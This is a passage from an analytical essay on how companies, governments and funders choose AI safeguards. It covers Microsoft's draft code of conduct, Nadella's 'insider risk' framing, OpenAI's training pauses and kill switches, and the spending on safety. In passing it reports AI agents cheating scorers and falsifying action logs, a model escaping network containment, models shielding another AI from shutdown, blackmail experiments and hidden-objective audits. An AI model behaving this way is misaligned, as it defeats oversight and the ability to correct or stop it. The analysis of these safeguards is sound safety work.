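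Tests for concealed goals can succeed if the testers have enough access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its internal workings or training data. One of the scoring errors gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Testers looking for ambition or resentment would probably have ignored that.

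Some safeguards work whatever an AI's motive, but a company with a mistaken theory of that motive may still make them too weak. Suppose three barriers each let through 10% of harmful actions and fail independently. A single harmful mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. But if an agent keeps looking for a way through and tries 1,000 different actions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company that expects only honest mistakes might be satisfied with the three barriers. Logging helps if people read the logs and act on them, because hundreds of failed attempts should be easy to notice.

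### Microsoft's code of conduct

A safeguard can fit an explanation without having come from it. To show that an explanation influenced a company's choice of safeguard, we would need evidence that the company believed the explanation before making the choice and would have chosen differently without that belief. Companies seldom publish their internal discussions, so we usually have only dates and stated reasons, and have to consider other possible causes such as law, customers, cost and public relations.

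In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used it in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

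Microsoft justified its draft code of conduct by citing the power of future systems. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), Microsoft predicts in the draft that AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and describes controlling such a force as "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". This resembles Geoffrey Hinton's worry about less intelligent beings trying to control more intelligent ones. But the rules don't depend on a theory that AI will be proud or ambitious. The rule about failing a task would apply to OpenAI's agents in July, which used methods they knew were forbidden.

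The reason and the rules therefore match quite well, but a rule works only if training makes the model follow it. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained to obey written rules still learned to cheat. Microsoft could have the same problem if it trains models to accept shutdown and then rewards them for getting past every obstacle to a task. An off switch outside the model's reach doesn't depend on the model's training in this way.

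The draft also leaves out many of the models that Microsoft's customers use. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), the draft binds Microsoft's own models but not those it hosts for other companies. Microsoft can't retrain another company's model, but it could require hosted models to meet similar standards. It would probably lose some business by doing so.

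There is good evidence that the belief came before the code. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, the part of the company that would have to follow the code, wrote his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* about containing powerful technology. In November 2025, he set up a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". The code, also described as "humanist", appeared ten months later. Of the cases here, this is the clearest sign of an executive's belief shaping a safeguard, although the belief was about control and didn't depend on AI having any particular motive.

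Commercial reasons could explain the timing. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until the companies renegotiated in October 2025. Microsoft then had its own advanced models to develop and sell, and by September 2026 customers had read about other companies' models breaking into businesses. Suleyman was also asking competitors to coordinate. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that he thought this would mean telling third parties how capable companies' models were. A company trying to catch up might lose less from this than the leaders would.

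Suleyman's views on consciousness led him to a different recommendation. *Microsoft AI CEO criticises Anthropic over model ‘rights’* (Daws, 2026) reports his warning that Anthropic risked alignment failures by training Claude to see itself as conscious. Avoiding such training helps only if a model's beliefs about its own consciousness affect how it behaves. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 treated Claude's consciousness as an open question. Training on documents about the constitution helped to reduce blackmail in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, which is mildly reassuring, but that training changed many things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a belief in being conscious.

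### Models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed safeguards that don't depend on explaining a model's motives. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), an essay published on 10 October, he set aside alignment as a hard problem and started with containment. He advised companies to treat models like employees with access to important systems, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or be compromised.

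He mainly recommends putting the controls outside the model, so that the model can't change its own permissions. He also wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that relies least on users' trust in the model.

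These measures follow directly from his reason, and the July break-ins support them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their actions, and tamper-proof records would have helped whether the agents were cheating for a score or covering up a rebellion.

Nadella repeated the comparison at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that he argued each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely adds that a bank doesn't let an analyst sign for the treasury account merely because the analyst is brilliant. The bank can withhold that authority without knowing whether the analyst is greedy.

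The comparison with employees has limits. A dishonest employee risks prison and usually has few accomplices, while hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Employees also work slowly enough for auditors to keep up. And when a company uses one model to check another, the checker may protect it, as models in the University of California study protected another AI from shutdown. Nadella partly anticipates this problem. He warns that models watching other models can become "nested black boxes", and he wants audit evidence to be independent of the model being checked.

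It is less clear that his picture of AI as an insider produced the recommendations, because he had already made one of them for commercial reasons. His October essay advises companies not to depend on a single model for an important outcome. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reports that he had earlier described the ability to switch models as a test of a company's sovereignty. He said this days after the US government forced Anthropic to cut off global access to two of its models. A customer who loses access to a supplier's model has good reason to want a second supplier, even if the model behaved perfectly.

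Microsoft also had products to sell. In July, according to ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*, Nadella promoted its in-house models as a way to cut costs and rely less on the leading AI companies. He also warned, according to ITPro's *‘A company should be able to use a model’*, that customers were "paying twice" because AI providers also gained access to their proprietary knowledge. His sales argument therefore already included reasons to distrust other companies' models before he compared models to insiders.

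Even the phrase "insider risk" came from software Microsoft sells, called Insider Risk Management. A roadmap entry describes new features for detecting risky uses of AI (Microsoft, 2025), and in March 2026 the company announced pay-as-you-go charges for monitoring the use of other companies' AI apps (Microsoft, 2026). The software monitors how employees use AI, not whether a model is misbehaving, so it isn't the system Nadella described. But customers who already buy it might find his comparison easy to accept.

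The comparison also affects who pays when something goes wrong. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) argues that the cost and liability now fall on buyers. If a model is like an employee, the company using it seems responsible for supervising it, and the supplier's responsibility is easier to overlook. But Nadella also asked for prompt disclosure of failures, which could embarrass Microsoft as a supplier. His published statements are consistent with both a sincere concern about security and an interest in selling it, and readers can't tell from them which mattered more.

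### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down its most advanced training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. These reasons concern what models had done and what a model might be able to do, not consciousness or a desire to rule.

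OpenAI responded with both kinds of safeguard. It promised to secure its research environments, which would help whatever the models' motives were. It also promised more alignment research and wider monitoring of the models' written reasoning. That monitoring works best if a model writes down what it is planning, and Baker's experiment shows how training can stop a model from doing so.

A second pause, of both training and evaluation, lasted from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had found a gap in the network filtering and gained limited access to the internet, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed. Understanding the model's motives better would not have fixed the switch. Companies need to test safeguards that don't depend on a model's motives as carefully as they test the models.

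In November, OpenAI described its new measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a separate system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

Even in 35 seconds, 1,200 agents running in parallel could do almost 12 hours of combined work. Somebody may also take much longer than that to give the order. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a fast switch wouldn't have helped unless somebody had recognised the danger and decided to use it.

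OpenAI also proposed a safeguard that depends much more on getting the diagnosis right. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that AI would be harder to analyse.

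A safety case can only address dangers that its writers take seriously. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades, and that they missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. An AI company that thinks a machine can't have goals could likewise write a thorough safety case that never considers hidden goals.

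The timing is some evidence that OpenAI's explanation influenced its safeguards. In late August, OpenAI shifted its explanation from the test to the training that came before it, and a month later the company proposed safety documents specifically for reinforcement learning runs.

But OpenAI had begun to slow training before it published that explanation, and two escapes onto the internet would be reason enough to disconnect the training systems. Someone who thought the models had awakened would also have disconnected those systems. The proposal for safety documents is better evidence because it addresses the stage where OpenAI thought the behaviour arose.

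Law probably explains only a little of this. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but its law doesn't require a company to pause training. Public relations may have mattered more, since OpenAI had to reassure customers and regulators after the attack. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company interested only in publicity could have chosen a measure that set it back less, though OpenAI is also the source for how much the pause set it back.

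OpenAI then asked other developers to accept shared limits, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of pausing alone. The rules would also need to define good monitoring, which the proposal doesn't do, and developers would define it differently depending on why they think AI might turn against people. A developer worried about cheating might be satisfied if people could see the model's methods, but one worried about concealed goals would also want evidence that the model wasn't hiding its reasons.

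### Governments promise human control

Government leaders talk about human control of AI but have not agreed on what threatens it. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published his warning that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

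Burnham's reason matches part of the plan. If AI improved itself quickly, governments would want to know about incidents early and have outsiders check the companies' claims. Those measures would help whether an AI was greedy or had learned the wrong goal. "Human control" is much less specific. It could mean that a person approves each important action, can stop the system, or only gave it the original task. A person had given the agents that attacked Hugging Face their original task, so they would meet the last definition.

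In its account of a November meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, China also said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details. Two years earlier, in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden made a more precise promise that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because that promise covers a specific decision and requires humans to make it, an inspector with enough access could at least tell what would break it.

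The evidence that a belief about AI motives produced these pledges is weak. Burnham gave his reason and announced the plan on the same day, and the coming G20 presidency gave him an occasion for both. He was also under pressure at home from a parliamentary committee that had called for an AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first. Such principles are easier for a government to adopt than a law, because they don't have to get through Parliament and companies can't be fined for ignoring them. They also let governments cooperate without first agreeing on why an AI might misbehave, which may be why leaders find the phrase "international principles" useful.

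### When an inaccurate picture leads to useful caution

Even an inaccurate story can lead to a safeguard. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war because it can't tell a game from reality. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like this could happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

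The story's thinking computer was far beyond the technology of the time, but the film drew attention to a real weakness. Limiting access to computers helps against both teenagers and spies. The film also plausibly influenced the directive, since the question prompted a review and the directive came after that review. But the directive gave the National Security Agency too much authority over civilian computers, and Congress took much of it back in 1987.

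Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a weaker example. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a sentient AI goes rogue and "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. But Reed said Biden might already have been worried, and the administration had been working on AI for months.

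These cases show how a frightening film might give a president a reason to consult experts, but they can't show that frightening pictures generally increase support for caution. In the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, reading about an AI with feelings had no consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI. People who find a story absurd may also start to distrust more careful warnings. A film can win support for an off switch without helping engineers choose a training method.

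### When the expected sign never appears

An inaccurate explanation becomes more dangerous when people treat the absence of the warning sign it predicts as evidence of safety. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and a company's theory predicts that 90 of the dangerous systems will show a particular sign and that no safe system will. If the theory is right, 910 systems won't show the sign and 10 of them will be dangerous, so a system without the sign has about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

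If the theory is wrong and only 10 of the dangerous systems show the sign, 90 remain among 990. The chance that a remaining system is dangerous is then about 9%, but the company still believes it is 1%. It may give these systems more access and watch them less closely because it thinks it has tested them.

A developer who expected a dangerous AI to announce that it was alive might train its models not to talk about having feelings, then take their silence as a good sign, even though their goals could be unchanged. Someone who expected open defiance would have a similar problem with a model that had learned to sound submissive.

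Companies can reduce this risk by deciding before a test what they would expect to see under each of several explanations. In the July attack, people looking only for rebellion would have found little, but people looking for cheating would have checked how the agents treated the scorer's evidence.

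## Where the money for safeguards goes

The people who fund safeguards may have their own beliefs about why AI would turn against people. An investor who thinks a machine can't want anything has little reason to fund research on hidden goals, but may fund software that stops employees from pasting secrets into a chatbot. If enough investors and donors think like this, folk theories are leading them to fund the wrong safeguards.

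To test that claim, we need to know where the money goes and why people say they spend it. The main kinds of spending are security products that companies buy, safety work inside AI companies, and research funded by governments and donors.

### Security products

Companies that use AI can buy software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. It looks for malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email, and it can stop a model from revealing confidential data. Large security firms have been buying the start-ups that make this software. According to press reports, in 2025 Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI for about $650 million, Check Point agreed to buy Lakera for about $300 million, and SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security for about $250 million. F5 said that year that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million. The four deals total almost $1.4 billion.

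A purchase price reflects what the buyer hopes to earn over many years, so it isn't comparable with a year's research budget. These firms are also buying customers and engineers, not just the product. Still, they evidently expect people to pay for this kind of protection.

Venture capitalists have put relatively little money into start-ups that work on AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field on LessWrong that draws on 323 documented events, counts about $268 million by June 2026. Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026) report in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* that venture capitalists invested $300 billion in the first quarter of 2026, including $188 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo. The safety start-ups' total over several years is less than 0.1% of that quarter's investment.

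### Safety work inside AI companies

AI companies rarely say what they spend on safety. Anthropic disclosed some figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

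Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the estimate leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power for safety classifiers, the programs that screen Claude's conversations. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a leading model, so a team could have many researchers and still use a small share of the computing power.

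We can roughly guess what 6% means in dollars. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. If half of that paid for computing power, and the July share was typical, safety work used about $290 million of computing power in those six months, excluding salaries. Both assumptions could be badly wrong. The 6% doesn't apply to all of Anthropic's computing spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that total at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, which presumably includes the cost of running Claude for customers.

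Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that the monitoring it introduced in August adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. The system covers only the riskiest work, so the 20% doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing.

A company's promises are a poor substitute for spending figures. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

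### Governments and donors

*A genealogy of AI safety* also counts individual grants, which add up to about $764 million between 2005 and June 2026. Governments overtook philanthropists around 2023. The largest government funders on the list are two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute, with $159 million, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with $74 million.

Much of the $764 million did not pay for alignment research. The largest category, at $326 million, is "field-building", which includes fellowships, organisations that pass money on to others, and big government programmes. Even grants for technical safety can be hard to classify. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in general support to OpenAI, which was building more capable AI as well as studying how to make it safe.

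The British institute's Alignment Project is a clearer case because it funds alignment research specifically. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. By February 2026 it had about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

Philanthropy is growing quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, describes these plans and totals as of mid-2026:

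- Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, is by far the largest donor and is on course to give more than twice as much as in 2025.
- Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, had directed $266 million to AI risk since 2018, up from $89 million at the end of 2025.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million this year, though it also supports causes such as animal welfare.
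- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn finances, plans to give between $20 million and $40 million.
- The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026, but this covers all its causes, including the life sciences.

Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses based on public statements, and adding them up would count some money twice. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were among its main supporters, so their totals already include part of this money.

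*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

| Spending | Latest figure | What the figure leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of four AI security start-ups, 2025 | About $1.4 billion, mostly from press reports | Leaves out what customers pay for the products; mixes in expected future profits |
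| Venture capital for AI safety start-ups, to June 2026 | About $268 million | Leaves out investments that nobody announced |
| Anthropic's safety work, one week in July 2026 | About 6% of research computing power | Leaves out salaries, safety classifiers and work that also improves capability |
| Individual grants, 2005 to June 2026 | About $764 million | Leaves out pledges and general donor totals; mixes in policy and training programmes |
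| Money that Longview directed, first half of 2026 | About $177 million | Overlaps with other donors' totals |

These figures don't establish that guardrail products receive far more than alignment research. If the rough guess about Anthropic is even half right, the company's computing power for safety cost more in six months than governments and donors gave in a typical year between 2024 and mid-2026, about $134 million in itemised grants. The comparison depends mostly on how much of the companies' own work counts as alignment research, which outsiders can't check.

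### What venture capitalists said they would fund

Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute, three organisations that promote responsible investment, surveyed 56 venture capitalists about responsible AI between September 2025 and February 2026. They also interviewed 30 venture capitalists and investors in venture funds. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that over 90% of those surveyed saw major opportunities in AI infrastructure that prioritises responsible design, and that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible practices were more likely to succeed financially. No survey shows what investors think an AI might want.

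"Responsible" here covers assurance systems (ways of checking that an AI works as its seller says), tools for governing how a company uses AI, and technologies that make customers trust it. This definition might include both an off switch that a capable model couldn't disable and a dashboard that lists a company's chatbots. Someone could agree that responsible AI is a major opportunity without having heard of alignment.

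The sample is also unlikely to represent investors in general. The organisers distributed the survey through the Reframe Venture and ImpactVC communities, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025). Reframe Venture's community alone included 500 venture capitalists already interested in responsible investment. In December, Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025) invited readers to take part and share the link. The organisers had 50 responses by then and were aiming for 100, but they ended with 56.

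People who answered such an invitation were probably keener on the subject than those who ignored it. UK Private Capital (2026) gives some sign of this, reporting that the language of responsible investing "took a back seat" to resilience, sovereignty and returns at an industry gathering in June.

Even these enthusiasts were not well prepared to act on their views. Oliver Nixon, who led the research, writes in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, while 84% were concerned about AI disempowering its users. Safety researchers use "disempowerment" to mean humanity's permanent loss of control, but Nixon discusses it as a problem of human agency in everyday products. The 84% therefore shouldn't count as support for the researchers' threat models.

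### What AI safety leaders would fund

A survey from February 2026 suggests that people who know the threat models don't simply want the opposite of what investors want. We might expect them to if folk theories were drawing investors away from the right safeguards. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of catastrophic risks, asked attendees whether their community should put more or less into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers.

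Respondents most wanted more work on human takeover with the help of AI, such as a dictatorship that uses obedient AI to make itself permanent. This topic scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by a misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight lean towards less work. The lean would have disappeared if eight people had each answered one step higher. It came almost entirely from those who expected human-level AI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work.

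The respondents were worried about AI, with a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. But when they chose up to three fields that deserved significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. Advocacy and policy ranked highest. Summit attendees also broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money, which would be a reason not to send more money to research even if they thought it vital.

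The wording of the question makes the results harder to interpret. Some people may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, while others may have wanted more for every problem. Critics also complained that the organisers had invited people from one part of the field and encouraged them to read memos, some of which argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

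This evidence suggests that safety leaders and investors have different but not opposite priorities. The danger the leaders most want more work on starts with a human motive, so even Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI can't have motives, could worry about it.

### Four explanations of the pattern

Folk theories are only one possible reason people divide their money as they do. The other possible reasons don't require anyone to be wrong about AI.

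| Explanation | What it predicts | What makes it hard to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Folk theories misdirect money | Funders with similar interests but different beliefs pay for different safeguards | Few funders state what they believe an AI might want |
| Buyers pay to prevent present failures | Spending follows incidents, lawsuits and customers' demands | The best figures end before the break-ins of July 2026 |
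| Alignment research is a public good | Companies spend too little alone, and governments, donors or joint bodies make up part of the difference | Some alignment research also improves products |
| Investors expect AI companies to do it | Investors back AI companies heavily and rarely fund safety separately | Investors would back those companies for profit anyway |

The explanation about present failures fits the investors' own account best. Nixon's reasons for funding responsible AI are that it avoids incidents, wins customers and satisfies large companies' purchasing rules. A bank can estimate the cost of losing customer data through a chatbot, but it can't easily estimate the cost of a goal that is still hidden in a model. OpenAI's new monitoring also fits this explanation, since the company introduced it after the attack on Hugging Face.

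A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Suppose an alignment research programme costs $100 million and would save each of ten AI companies $30 million in expected losses. Together they would gain a net $200 million, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $70 million. Each would rather wait for another to pay, even if all ten understood the threat models perfectly.

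Companies appear to face this problem. Anthropic said it would expect its published measurements to shift if companies coordinated on pacing the frontier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Sharing the cost is a sensible way to pay for a public good, although companies might also set up such a body to get ahead of regulators.

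But companies can charge for some alignment research. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, which made chatbots far more useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 papers on this method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Fortune discusses Anthropic's alignment work under the heading "Safety leads to sales", because businesses want models that follow instructions. The public-good explanation therefore works best for research with no obvious customer, such as how to control systems much more capable than today's.

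Even within one company, extra safety research takes computing power from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take this power either from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but delays better services for customers. If those services would be valuable enough, it is better to take the power only from customers. Otherwise, it is better to take some from capability research as well. In one scenario, giving safety research priority over customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but the calculation doesn't require a theory of what an AI wants.

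The last explanation, that investors leave safety to AI companies, fits the gap between $188 billion and $268 million. Few venture firms have a public policy on AI safety, while the companies they fund often advertise one. But the same gap would appear if investors never thought about safety. Their reaction when a company cuts its safety work could show which explanation is right, because investors who had been relying on that work should object or fund a replacement.

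### Reasons that investors and donors have given

The best evidence that folk theories direct money would be a written reason for a grant or investment that includes an AI's motive for turning against people. Elon Musk came close in June 2014, when he told CNBC that he had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a profit. He said there was a potentially dangerous outcome and mentioned *The Terminator*, so the film was at least part of his explanation. But the money went to companies building AI, not to safeguards.

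In January 2015, three months after he compared AI to a demon, Musk made his next large payment, giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said that leading AI researchers considered safety important and that he agreed with them. Academics competed for the grants with their own proposals, so the money paid for work on problems that researchers thought were worth studying, whatever Musk imagined an AI might want.

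Other wealthy technologists fund researchers' ideas. Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Tallinn's stated priorities include off switches, limits on the speed of AI development and certification of data centres. In their published priorities, these donors mention threats and remedies but say little about pride, greed or awakening. Longview runs a Digital Minds Fund, but someone can care about an AI's welfare without believing that consciousness would make it attack people.

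Venture capitalists rarely discuss why AI might turn against people when they publish their reasons for investing. Nixon's article mentions the fund ex/ante, which invests in tools for privacy, security and reliable information because it expects customers to want them. Reframe Venture promised readers a guide to AI with "no superintelligence talk, no anthropomorphising". Companies raising money may also prefer to avoid the topic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic, in the filing for its sale of shares, mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Investors might discuss motives more freely in private memos, which outsiders seldom see.

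Andreessen is the most promising case for the claim, because he has published his theory and his firm has spent money in line with it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a political fund opposed to AI regulation started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Someone who thinks a rogue AI is impossible would see little point in rules to prevent one. But an investor in AI companies could oppose regulation to protect those investments, whatever they believed about rogue AI.

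The link between technologists' folk theories and how money for safeguards is divided is plausible but unproven. Andreessen's spending would be much better evidence if his beliefs conflicted with his financial interests. An investor who privately feared that AI systems might have hidden goals, but funded only guardrail products because customers would pay for them, would have the same public record as one who had never heard of such threat models.
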